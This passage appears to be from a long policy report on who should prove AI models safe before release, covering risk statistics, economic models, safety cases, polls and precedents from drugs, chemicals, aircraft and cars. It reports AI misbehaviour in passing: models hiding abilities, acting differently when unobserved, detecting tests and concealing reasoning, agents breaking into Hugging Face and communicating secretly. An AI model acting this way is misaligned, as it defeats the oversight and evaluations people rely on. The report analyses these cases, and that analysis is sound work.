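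This weakens the claim that only public release can reveal rare faults, but doesn't refute it. Jones and colleagues forecast at most about a thousandfold beyond their test, whereas going from 1,000 test requests to 1.2 billion conversations would be more than a millionfold increase. They also assumed that the public's requests would resemble the test requests and that attackers would not adapt. They suggest drawing test requests from past use or a small beta test, which would help with the mix of requests but not with attackers who adapt to the new model. The developer also has to name a behaviour before forecasting it, so the method cannot find a fault that nobody has thought of.

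### Three economic models of release

A developer can use statistics to work out how much a test has ruled out. Whether to release anyway depends on how much harm mistakes would cause and who would bear it, and economists have built models of that choice.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models one developer and a population of identical households. The developer chooses how novel to make its algorithm. More novelty brings more benefit but also more uncertainty about the harm to everyone, including people who do not use the algorithm. The developer charges a price that captures the whole benefit but bears only its own share of the harm.

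Suppose there are 99 households and one developer, and the algorithm brings a total benefit of 100. The developer will release it at once if the expected harm to itself is at most 100. A planner who counted everyone's losses would do so only if the expected harm to each of the 100 parties was at most 1. If the expected harm per party is between 1 and 100, the developer would release the algorithm immediately, but the planner would test it first.

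The test in this model is a beta test on a very small group. It reveals the harm perfectly, after which the developer or regulator decides whether to release the algorithm to everyone. The model gives different answers for different kinds of regulation:

- **Approval alone:** This is not enough, even if the regulator makes the right decision about every release. The developer still makes its algorithms too novel, because it bears so little of the harm from those that pass.
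- **Full liability:** If the developer must pay for all the harm to others, it makes the same choices as the planner, with no need for approval.
- **Liability capped at revenue:** The developer withdraws harmful algorithms once the harm is known, but it is still too willing to skip the test, because it would never have to pay for the worst outcomes.
- **Capped liability with compulsory testing:** This comes close to the best result as long as the test is short compared with the product's life. It wastes some time on algorithms that were safe enough to release immediately.

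Compulsory testing does not necessarily make developers more cautious. In one numerical example, the planner would choose a novelty level of 0.16 if it had to release without a test, but 10.7 if it could test first. The unregulated developer would choose 0.6 and release immediately. The planner can try a more novel algorithm when it tests first because it can withdraw a bad one after the test.

The results are worse when the harm falls on users who do not foresee it, such as people who become lonelier from using a companion app. In that version of the model, the developer suffers none of the harm, and without regulation it never tests or withdraws the product.

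The model's weakest assumption is that the test is perfect. A very small group cannot reveal a rare fault, as the rule of three shows, or an effect that appears only at scale. Guerreiro and colleagues note that the model could allow larger tests to reveal more, though this would make it more complex. The case for making developers liable seems stronger than the case for a tiny trial, since liability still gives them a reason to look for harms after release.

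In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that makes many sectors of the economy grow faster but could also cause a disaster through misuse. People learn about this risk over time, and after a disaster some sectors may be unable to go back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore recommend adopting the new technology slowly at first, then faster if the danger does not appear. If the damage would grow in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Firms that ignore part of the damage adopt too quickly, and a single rule for every sector helps but does not generally solve the problem.

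In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans disputes the assumption that people learn about harms by waiting. If people discover harms only by using AI, slow adoption postpones the discovery. His model generally favours faster adoption, so that harms come to light and regulators can respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger if adoption can be reversed.

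### The assumptions that reverse the advice

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice and Gans's apply to different conditions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The conditions differ mainly in whether a release can be undone and whether anyone can learn about the harm without releasing the system.

Waiting is most attractive when a release is permanent and researchers can study the danger in a laboratory. An open-weight model that might help someone make a weapon fits this description fairly well.

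Early release is most attractive when the developer can withdraw the product and the harm appears only in use. A chatbot's effect on how students learn is a plausible example, provided the chatbot runs on the company's own computers. But schools can become locked in, so a release is reversible only if the company can withdraw the product and users can do without it.

The hardest case is a permanent release whose harms appear only in use, because neither more laboratory work nor a quick withdrawal would help much. The developer could first offer the model to a limited group through an interface and postpone the open-weight version, so that some harms appear while it can still withdraw the model. However, the developer would learn little about effects that appear only with hundreds of millions of users.

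Gans's argument also depends on people noticing the harm and acting on it. If a company keeps its records private, or regulators take years to respond, faster adoption produces more harm without much more learning. So the economic case for iterative deployment also supports monitoring systems closely and giving someone the power to stop their deployment.

### The burden of proof as a decision rule

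The two mistakes that Kalra and Paddock describe also face a regulator deciding about a drug or an AI model. It can release something dangerous or hold back something safe. Let p now be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the cost of wrongly releasing it, and D the cost of wrongly delaying it. Releasing is the better choice if:

p × H < (1 − p) × D

This is the same as requiring p to be less than D / (D + H), so that fraction is a standard of proof. If a wrongful release would be 99 times as bad as a wrongful delay, p must be below 1 per cent. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, p only has to be below 50 per cent.

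In this example, experts put the chance that Heron, the hypothetical model from the weapons trial, is dangerous at 2 per cent. If it is safe, holding it back for three months would cost $10 million in lost benefits. If it is dangerous, releasing it as open weights would cause $990 million in damage. If Heron ran behind an interface, the company could withdraw it after the first signs of trouble, which would cut the damage to $190 million.

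| Release and who counts the cost | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of holding back | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, society | $19.8 million | $9.8 million | Hold back |
| Interface, society | $3.8 million | $9.8 million | Release |
| Open weights, developer that bears 5% of the damage | $1.0 million | $9.8 million | Release |

The evidence is the same in every row, but being able to withdraw the model is enough to change society's best choice. A developer that keeps the benefits but pays for only a twentieth of the damage would release a model that society should hold back, which is a good reason not to let the developer set its own standard of proof.

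A further test could also change the decision. Suppose a new test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. If Heron passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, and society can accept an open-weight release. If the test flags Heron, the chance rises to about 14 per cent, and Heron should stay off the market. Using the test would cut society's expected cost from $9.8 million to about $4.9 million, so it is worth running if it costs less than the $4.9 million saved, including the cost of waiting for the result.

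Under this rule, the standard for the burden of proof is the fraction D / (D + H), and the default is whichever choice has the lower expected loss on the existing evidence. The developer will often be able to produce new evidence most cheaply, because it already has the model and the staff who understand it. But it also has a reason to design a test that Heron will pass, so someone else may need to choose or check the test.

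The rule is only as reliable as its inputs, and p is the hardest to defend. One expert might say 0.5 per cent and another 5, and for an open-weight release those estimates lead to opposite decisions. A cautious regulator might use an upper limit instead of its best estimate. If it entered 6 per cent for the interface release, it would hold Heron back, although its best estimate of 2 per cent favours release by $6 million. It would do better to use its best estimate for p and account for the severity of a disaster in H.

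For the worst disasters, H can outweigh everything else. If releasing a dangerous Heron could cost $100 billion, p would have to be below about 1 in 10,000 to justify release, and a trial with 80 volunteers cannot show that p is that low. Neither could a much larger trial if the experts disagreed about what it measured. The developer would then have to make a disaster less costly or less likely, for example by keeping the weights on its own computers and limiting who can use the model.

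## The arguments over who should prove what

When experts disagree about how dangerous a model like Heron is, people argue over who should investigate further and whether the model should be on sale in the meantime. Many people who work on AI safety think the developer should investigate and keep the model off the market until it has finished. Their opponents think no developer could satisfy such a rule, and that it would leave a few rich companies in control of AI.

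### The case for a burden on developers

In a 2023 blog post, *Shifting the burden of proof*, AI policy researcher Akash Wasil argued that companies should have to show that their models are safe. He had noticed that some people who evaluate language models looked for signs of danger and, if they found none, considered the model safe. He called this a dangerous precedent.

The burden of proof affects whether a developer benefits from a poor test. Suppose outside evaluators get three days with a version of Heron that refuses half their requests, and they find nothing. If the evaluators must prove danger, the developer gains from having limited their access. If the developer must prove safety, those three days barely help its case, so it has a reason to offer more time and better access. This argument for putting the burden on the developer is persuasive because it holds even if the developer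 is entirely selfish.

It also seems fair that whoever creates a risk and collects the revenue should pay to investigate it, especially since the developer already holds records that a regulator would have to request. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, argued that those who put AI systems into the world should prove that the systems perform as claimed. It quoted three advocacy groups who objected to leaving the job to "under-resourced enforcement agencies or afflicted users".

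For most products, courts and insurers can make a company pay after something goes wrong. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that this fails for a catastrophe, because no one could pay for the harm, and that only licensing and testing beforehand would work. It adds that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of that. A company with bills of that size would find it hard to hold back a model because of an inconclusive test.

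*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea that developers should prove safety into a procedure. A regulator lists the kinds of disaster it wants to prevent and sets the highest acceptable probability for each. The developer must then show that its activities keep each risk below its limit. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major global threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for.

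To argue that a model is safe, the developer could use evidence about what the model does, how it works inside and how the company trained it. It could also cite organisational measures such as its protection against theft and its plans for emergencies. To check the evidence about a model's inner workings, Wasil and colleagues suggest giving the developer perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of which ignore instructions whenever they infer that nobody is watching. All 100 would behave identically during the test, so the developer would have to find the deceptive ones by examining their inner workings. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on models' inner workings that could add much to an argument for safety.

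Stuart Russell has made a similar case to a wider public. In February 2026 he accused technology executives of playing Russian roulette (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that companies slow down, Russell told NDTV in *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that this was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted a barrier that developers could pass only by showing that their systems had the necessary safety properties, as aircraft makers must.

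Russell's standard of proof would allow a yearly risk of about 1 in 100 million of losing control of a superintelligent system, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report of his column in the Guardian. He says that some heads of AI companies put the risk at 1 in 10 or 1 in 5. He also wrote that it is acceptable for certifying a new aircraft to take more than a year.

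Russell concedes that "safe" is hard to define. In an interview with Sinha, *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, he suggested starting with a few obviously unacceptable behaviours, such as systems copying themselves without control, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. A developer could then try to rule these out. He thinks even this would be very difficult in practice, because nobody understands how the systems work.

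### The case against

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, thinks nobody can meet such a burden for a general-purpose model. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he compares these models to computers and pens, which nobody can guarantee against misuse. He argues that the only way to ensure people never misuse a full model is to stop them from using it directly.

Russell's own figure supports Howard. By the rule of three, a developer that relied on a clean record to show a risk below 1 in 100 million a year would need about 300 million years of operation without a disaster. The safety requirement would be a ban if officials enforced it literally. Otherwise, they might accept evidence from which the public would learn little about safety, such as proof that a chatbot never uses a particular insult, or thousands of pages that only a company with a large legal department could write.

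Delay also has victims, but they are hard to find. If Heron gives someone dangerous medical advice, that person may complain, sue or talk to a newspaper. If a regulator holds back a model that would have helped researchers find a treatment a year sooner, the patients who die in that year will probably never know. A regulator who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to be too cautious, and critics have long said this about drug approval. Even someone who wants delay can recognize this harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for slower progress, but in it Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

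A slow approval process could also hold back a careful company while a careless one, perhaps in another country, released first.

Howard's larger worry is concentrated power. If the public can use only a restricted service, company insiders with the full model can do far more with it than anyone else. Licensing makes it harder for newcomers to catch up, and gives the regulated companies a reason to seek control of the board that issues licences. More recent critics have taken up this point. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, the founder of Cohere, a smaller AI company, asked why a handful of dominant companies should define the safety standards for everyone. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, David Sacks, a former White House adviser, sees the leading companies' pleas for government intervention as requests for protection from competition.

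Howard would regulate uses instead. A hospital or power station would have to disclose that it was connecting an AI system to its equipment, and officials would inspect the riskiest connections in advance. If AI could help someone make a pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, he would secure the printers, which he thinks would be a much smaller job than restricting all the world's computers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly complained that approval before release focuses on how systems perform in tests, when what matters is what they do in the world.

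Regulating use works well when officials know where the dangerous uses are, but less well when the developer is the user. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the company's own safety test, which counts against Howard's argument that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. METR thinks that even storing the weights of a powerful model can be an unacceptable threat, because someone might steal them. A rule on use would therefore have to apply well before the developer had any customers.

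The concern about power is harder to answer. A law can spare small companies by applying only to the largest models, as California's does, but anyone who wanted to compete with the leading companies would still have to pay for the tests. A requirement to monitor users or to be able to withdraw a model also rules out open weights, which are the main way outsiders get a full model.

### Added risk over existing tools

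Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a different comparison in a 2024 paper on open-weight models. They asked how much risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, and called this its marginal risk. In Heron's weapons trial, the best estimate of the marginal risk is the 7.5-point gap between the two groups, not the full success rate of the group that used Heron.

Opponents of making developers prove safety want regulators to show that a model adds a serious risk before restricting it. Some of them doubt that AI is as new a danger as it seems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compare it to electricity and the internet, which brought great change, rather than to a separate species. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by people who have spent much of their careers studying predictions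 of environmental catastrophe, concludes that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the sensible precautions are less drastic than either side expects.

Marginal risk is a good measure, but it does not determine who should measure it. A law could just as easily require the developer to show that its model adds little risk. The baseline also matters. Suppose a regulator allows each new model to raise a novice's chance of success by up to 3 percentage points over the tools already available, and ten models in a row each raise it by 2. Every model passes, but after the tenth, a novice's chance of success is 20 points higher than at the start. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every model with the tools that existed on a fixed date.

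### How a safety case answers the impossibility objection

Regulators approve aeroplanes even though nobody can prove that an aeroplane will never crash. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies to AI a method that six British industries already use. A safety case makes a limited claim, for example that the chance of Heron causing thousands of deaths during the next six months is below 1 in 1,000. The developer supplies evidence and an argument connecting it to the claim. An evaluator, such as a regulator, then judges whether the case meets the threshold of 1 in 1,000.

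This answers much of Howard's objection. No one can prove that a pen is harmless, but it is easy to argue that nobody will kill thousands of people with one.

A limited claim also makes the tests more informative. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a bar that engineers test at a specified load and temperature. The bar can pass or fail because someone decided beforehand what it must withstand. Testers who attack a language model usually work through known faults without such a standard, so finding no faults does not establish that the model is fit for a particular use.

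Clymer and colleagues start with everything the developer wants to deploy, including the models, other software and the people who review flagged messages. The developer lists the outcomes it must prevent and defends its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the weights. It then divides the system into parts, estimates the risk from each part alone, and considers how the parts might cause harm together. This last step is easy to neglect. According to Breakthrough Journal, the agents in the Hugging Face breach used message boards to communicate secretly. Testing one agent by itself would not have shown that.

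The argument for each part can take one of four forms, and Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from the first toward the last as models become more powerful.

| Kind of argument | What the developer claims | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the disaster even without restrictions | Users find a method that the testers missed |
| Control | The model might be able to cause it, but safeguards such as monitoring prevent this | Users or the model get round the safeguards |
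| Trustworthiness | The model could cause it but reliably behaves as intended | Rare inputs, unfamiliar conditions, or a model that is waiting for a chance to misbehave |
| Deference | Trustworthy AI advisers judge the model to be safe | The advisers are less reliable than they seem |

### An example: Heron and the hospital network

Suppose the developer wants to show that for the next six months nobody without hacking experience could use Heron to break into a hospital's computer network. It chooses an inability argument, which should hold even if users had the full model with no safeguards.

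The developer's attack team first lists the ways a novice might use Heron. It then builds a practice network and divides the break-in into three stages: finding a flaw, using it to get in, and reaching the patient records. If Heron cannot do these easier tasks, it presumably cannot attack a real hospital.

Heron might fail only because it refuses or has not seen the task before, so engineers train it further on recordings of experts at work. To check that this training brings out hidden skills, they test the training on a copy of another model that they have taught to hide an ability.

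Heron then makes 300 attempts at each stage and fails every time. By the rule of three, its success rate at each stage is probably below 1 per cent. If an attacker had to complete all three stages in one go, the chance of success would be at most about 1 in a million per attempt, or 1 in 1,000 over a thousand attempts.

The strength of that case depends on the attacker having to start again after each failure. A real attacker could save their progress and repeat only the stage that had failed. With a 1 per cent chance of success per try, each stage would take about 100 tries on average and the whole break-in about 300, which a computer could run overnight. If attackers can save their progress, the 900 failures are nearly worthless as evidence of safety.

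The developer could run many more attempts or find out why Heron fails. If it always loses track after 20 steps and the shortest stage takes 200, that explanation would be more convincing than another thousand failures.

The case must also hold for six months. Users may connect Heron to new software that helps it plan, and the testers are unlikely to have found the best such software. Clymer and colleagues think the developer would have to argue that its testers were good enough compared with the attackers. The developer could also watch for improvements and reassess the model when they came. This would work for a service, but not for open weights that people had already downloaded.

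### What remains difficult

Somebody must choose the threshold. Clymer and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 as an example, Wasil and colleagues suggest 1 in 100,000 for the gravest risks, and Russell wants 1 in 100 million a year. The strictest is 100,000 times lower than the loosest, so the choice of threshold may matter more than any test result.

A threshold also needs a time period and a limit on how many times companies can use it. If companies released 20 models a year, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 18 per cent. An evaluator who looked at one model at a time could approve all 200. Wasil and colleagues would have regulators set the limits, which seems right, since a developer does not bear most of the damage.

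A developer that writes its own safety case wants a particular conclusion, and may stop investigating once the result is good enough. Clymer and colleagues propose that evaluators also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and weigh it against the safety case. Auditors would keep checking after approval and could revoke it.

The auditors need to be independent for this to help. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns of a conflict of interest if developers choose their own auditors, and proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, which would put insurers' own money at stake. Insurers would probably examine ordinary risks carefully, but they would be less useful for a disaster larger than they could pay for, which is the kind that safety cases are mainly meant to prevent.

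The most serious problem arises once a model is capable of great harm, because the developer can no longer use the inability argument. It can rely on control, but must then show that neither users nor the model can defeat the safeguards. Or it can argue that the model is trustworthy, but Clymer and colleagues said in 2024 that doing this for advanced systems would probably need fundamental advances in research.

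*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that researchers who tested OpenAI's Astra found it could tell it was in a test about half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Good behaviour in tests and harmless-looking reasoning, two of the main kinds of evidence for trustworthiness, had therefore become less reliable. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

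The impossibility objection therefore still applies, but more narrowly. A developer can often make a reasonable safety case for a weak model, and sometimes for a stronger one with good safeguards. For the most capable models it may have no convincing case, and a strict burden of proof would keep them off the market until research made one possible. Howard would call that a ban, while Russell would accept the delay, as he would for an aircraft.

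### How far developers have bound themselves

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2025, when, according to 80,000 Hours, it revised its safety framework to allow weaker requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

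With clauses like these, the least careful company can lower the standard for everyone. Russell says in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that a chief executive who held back a release until the control problem was solved would lose their job. He adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind want to stop only if everyone else does, and that one chief executive told him he expected governments to do nothing until a Chernobyl-scale disaster. Sacks replies that companies can slow down whenever they like without anyone's approval. Nothing forbids one company from waiting, but Amodei argues that competition law may treat an agreement among several as collusion.

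Companies do sometimes wait, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests on Astra. In September it called for safety cases before frontier training continues. This would impose the burden of proof much earlier than release, as METR has recommended, and Clymer and colleagues thought their method could be adapted to decisions about training. OpenAI's plan is only a proposal, and the company has kept the power to decide when its own evidence is good enough.

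In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a plan to make voluntary safety testing mandatory, which Marcus quotes in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. Companies would at first volunteer their models to a standards body for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, the default would shift from release to no release, and a model would have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

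Six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026. Common Dreams dismisses it as close to no regulation. Anthropic's draft bill would bind companies by law, but Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) stresses how serious a danger the government would have to identify before it could block a model.

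### What Americans told pollsters

Several polls in September and October 2026 asked Americans about the pace and safety of AI. One of them, by Reuters and Ipsos, questioned 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 per cent said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23 per cent said the opposite. Most also wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

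A few days later, on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86 per cent of respondents said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) and elbalad.news' *استطلاع*, an Egyptian report, both describe this as a vast majority. The Egyptian report adds that respondents held this view even if the standards slowed development, and that 74 per cent had little or no confidence in the people who run AI companies. These findings give some support to having outsiders check a developer's evidence.

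The public is much less united on whether to wait. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent wanted to pause the development of powerful systems until someone could assess their safety, 47 per cent wanted to slow it down for the same purpose, 14 per cent preferred the current pace and 5 per cent wanted a faster one. Only those who chose a pause clearly favour something like a proof-of-safety rule, and the question was about development, not release.

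Other polls also found more support for slowing AI down than for stopping it. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely, and that people thought companies and the government should share responsibility for managing it. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow.

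The wording affects these figures. In the Reuters poll, 55 per cent said that slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent said it would be bad, which leaves about a third who were unsure or did not answer. The choices in Quinnipiac's poll mentioned assessing safety, and 77 per cent picked either a slowdown or a pause. People may be more willing to accept delay when they know what it is for. But people who agree on independent standards could still disagree about what should happen to a model like Heron when the tests are inconclusive, which a poll question about standards does not cover.

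## How other industries placed the burden

When nobody is sure a product is safe, US law treats drugs, chemicals, aircraft and cars each differently. The European Union takes yet another approach to chemicals.

| Product | Who produces the evidence | Standard | Default | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines since 1962 | Maker | Safe, and effective for a stated use | No sale | Maker or regulator |
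| US chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | Regulator | Unreasonable risk that no milder rule would control | Sale | Maker, or regulator if it met the standard |
| EU chemicals since 2007 | Maker or importer | A complete file of safety data | No sale without the file | Maker, or regulator if it shows unacceptable risk |
| US aircraft | Maker | Compliance with detailed safety rules | No passenger flights | Regulator, by grounding the aircraft |
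| US cars | Maker, which certifies itself | Compliance with federal standards, where they exist | Sale | Maker or regulator, through a recall |

### Medicines: when silence stopped counting as approval

In 1937 an American company sold the drug sulfanilamide as a syrup made with a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. *Food and drug administration’s critical path initiative* traces the drug law of 1938 to this disaster. The law made companies send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but a company could start selling the drug if the FDA did not reject the application within 60 days, a deadline the agency could extend to 180 days.

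The law barely regulated drugs that were still in testing. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, companies could give these drugs to any qualified investigator as long as they labelled them experimental. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), by the political scientist David Seidman, describes how Americans received thalidomide under these rules. The sedative caused deformities in thousands of babies in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the US market because she thought the tests were inadequate. But 1,200 American doctors had already received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and doctors did not have to tell them it was experimental. Ten babies born to American women who took these tablets early in pregnancy had deformities.

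Critics complain that AI companies' public releases are really tests. The reverse happened with thalidomide, which was in effect released to patients under the name of testing. Those patients had neither the safeguards of a proper trial nor those of an approved drug.

In 1962, Congress required drug companies to send the FDA a plan before testing a drug on people and to obtain the subjects' consent. Companies also had to show through controlled trials that the drug worked, and the FDA's silence no longer counted as approval.

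*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how companies expose people to new drugs in phases. Phase I looks for basic toxicity, usually in 20 to 100 healthy people. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients, typically several hundred in Phase II and up to about 3,000 in Phase III. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 people with no case of a side effect rules out only rates above 1 in 1,000, so drug companies also discover some faults only after the public starts using the product. AI developers are right that this happens, but a drug company has by then ruled out the common faults under a plan that somebody outside the company could stop.

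Promises to study a product after release are less reliable. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

### What the delay cost

The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages when it applied to sell a preparation of epinephrine in 1938, and about 72,000 when it applied to sell the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to estimate what patients had lost because of the stricter rules.

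Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used 15 years of earlier data on prescriptions and spending on doctors to predict how many they would have introduced without the new law. He got about 41 a year, so he blamed the law for the entire drop. He then weighed the money patients saved on useless drugs against the benefits they lost from useful ones, and calculated a net cost equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases.

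The evidence that regulation slowed innovation is fairly good. Peltzman cited a comparison with Britain, where the rules had not tightened in the same way. In 1960–61 companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs in the United States as in Britain, but in 1966–71 they introduced only about half as many.

His estimate of the harm to patients is weaker. He assumed that doctors would gradually stop prescribing drugs that did not work, so when sales of new drugs held up well over four years, he concluded that few of them were useless. But Seidman points out that doctors generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments, and steady sales may only show that nobody noticed the failures. The same caution applies when a chatbot company cites its number of users as proof of benefit.

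Peltzman also used reviews by the American Medical Association to class 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as possibly ineffective, but only 2 of 94 from 1964–70. That suggests the law kept out some useless drugs, though he calculated that people had wasted little money on them. He left drug safety to a longer study, so the 5 to 10 per cent doesn't include any disasters that the law prevented.

The FDA has since become more flexible. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than half of the products approved between 1980 and 2022 had a special designation or used a faster route. Some companies could rely on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients lived longer. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The companies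 still had to produce the evidence, so lawmakers can speed up approval without moving the burden to the regulator.

### Chemicals: ten years of work for a ban that failed

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put most of the burden on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A company had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but did not have to test the chemical first. The EPA could order tests only after finding that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people would be substantially exposed to it, so it often needed evidence before it could require more. Rothschild (2024) writes that nobody has tested the vast majority of chemicals for safety.

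Asbestos should have been easy to regulate, because scientists already knew it caused cancer. The EPA began work in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and banned most asbestos products in 1989. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method, and cost $450 million to $800 million. Companies sued, and the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals sent the rule back to the agency in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

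The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous. But the act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection, so the court held that a ban required more proof than a milder rule. It faulted the EPA for comparing a ban only with doing nothing further, without estimating how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save, and at what cost. It also objected that the EPA had not assessed the substitutes for asbestos, some of which also cause cancer.

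Some of these criticisms were sound. The ban on asbestos pipe, for example, would have cost $43 million to $76 million for each life the EPA estimated it would save. But the EPA had to gather this evidence while companies went on selling the product. According to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*, only the ban on new uses survived. Rothschild adds that the agency never again tried to ban a chemical under the original act.

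Congress rewrote the act in 2016. It removed the "least burdensome" test, made it easier for the EPA to order tests, and required the agency to decide on each new chemical before a company could make it. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos in use in the United States, 35 years after its first attempt.

The EU had chosen the opposite default in its 2007 REACH regulation, under the slogan "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety data, and larger quantities require more data. This is less strict than drug approval. The EU's chemicals agency examines only some files closely, and registration does not mean anyone has judged the substance safe. For most substances, the authorities must still show an unacceptable risk before restricting them.

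AI law could adopt the sliding scale. A developer might have to run a few tests for a model with 10,000 users and many more for one with 100 million.

### Aircraft: who checks the maker's evidence

Russell and Amodei have both compared AI with aviation, where the maker must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before an airline carries passengers. Engineers usually aim to keep the chance of a failure that would destroy the aircraft to about one in a billion per flight hour. They could not show this with test flights, because the rule of three would require 3 billion hours without such a failure. Instead, they calculate the chance from the failure rates of individual parts and their backups. This works because engineers understand how the parts fit together, and nobody yet understands a large language model in that way.

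The FAA also lets a maker's own employees approve much of the design on the agency's behalf. The danger of this became clear with the Boeing 737 MAX, which had new software that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing made it more powerful during development without fully informing the FAA. In October 2018, a faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and all 189 people on board died.

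FAA analysts then estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

Boeing formally bore a strict burden of proof for the 737 MAX, but it also judged much of the evidence. The default also changed after certification, when serious doubts that would previously have kept the aircraft on the ground no longer stopped it from flying.

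### Cars: Tesla's beta on public roads

American carmakers do not need approval before they sell a car. Under a 1966 law, they certify for themselves that it meets federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys and tests some models, and it can order a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk. Self-certification works reasonably well when a standard describes a test that anyone can repeat, such as crashing a car into a barrier at a set speed.

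No federal standard described how well a car should drive itself through a city. In October 2020, Tesla gave a small group of customers software it called Full Self-Driving Beta, which steered and braked on city streets while the driver remained responsible. It later extended access to drivers who scored well on its own measure of safe driving, and in November 2022 it opened the beta to everyone in North America who had paid for the software. Tesla had to certify its cars' brakes and seat belts, but not how well the software drove.

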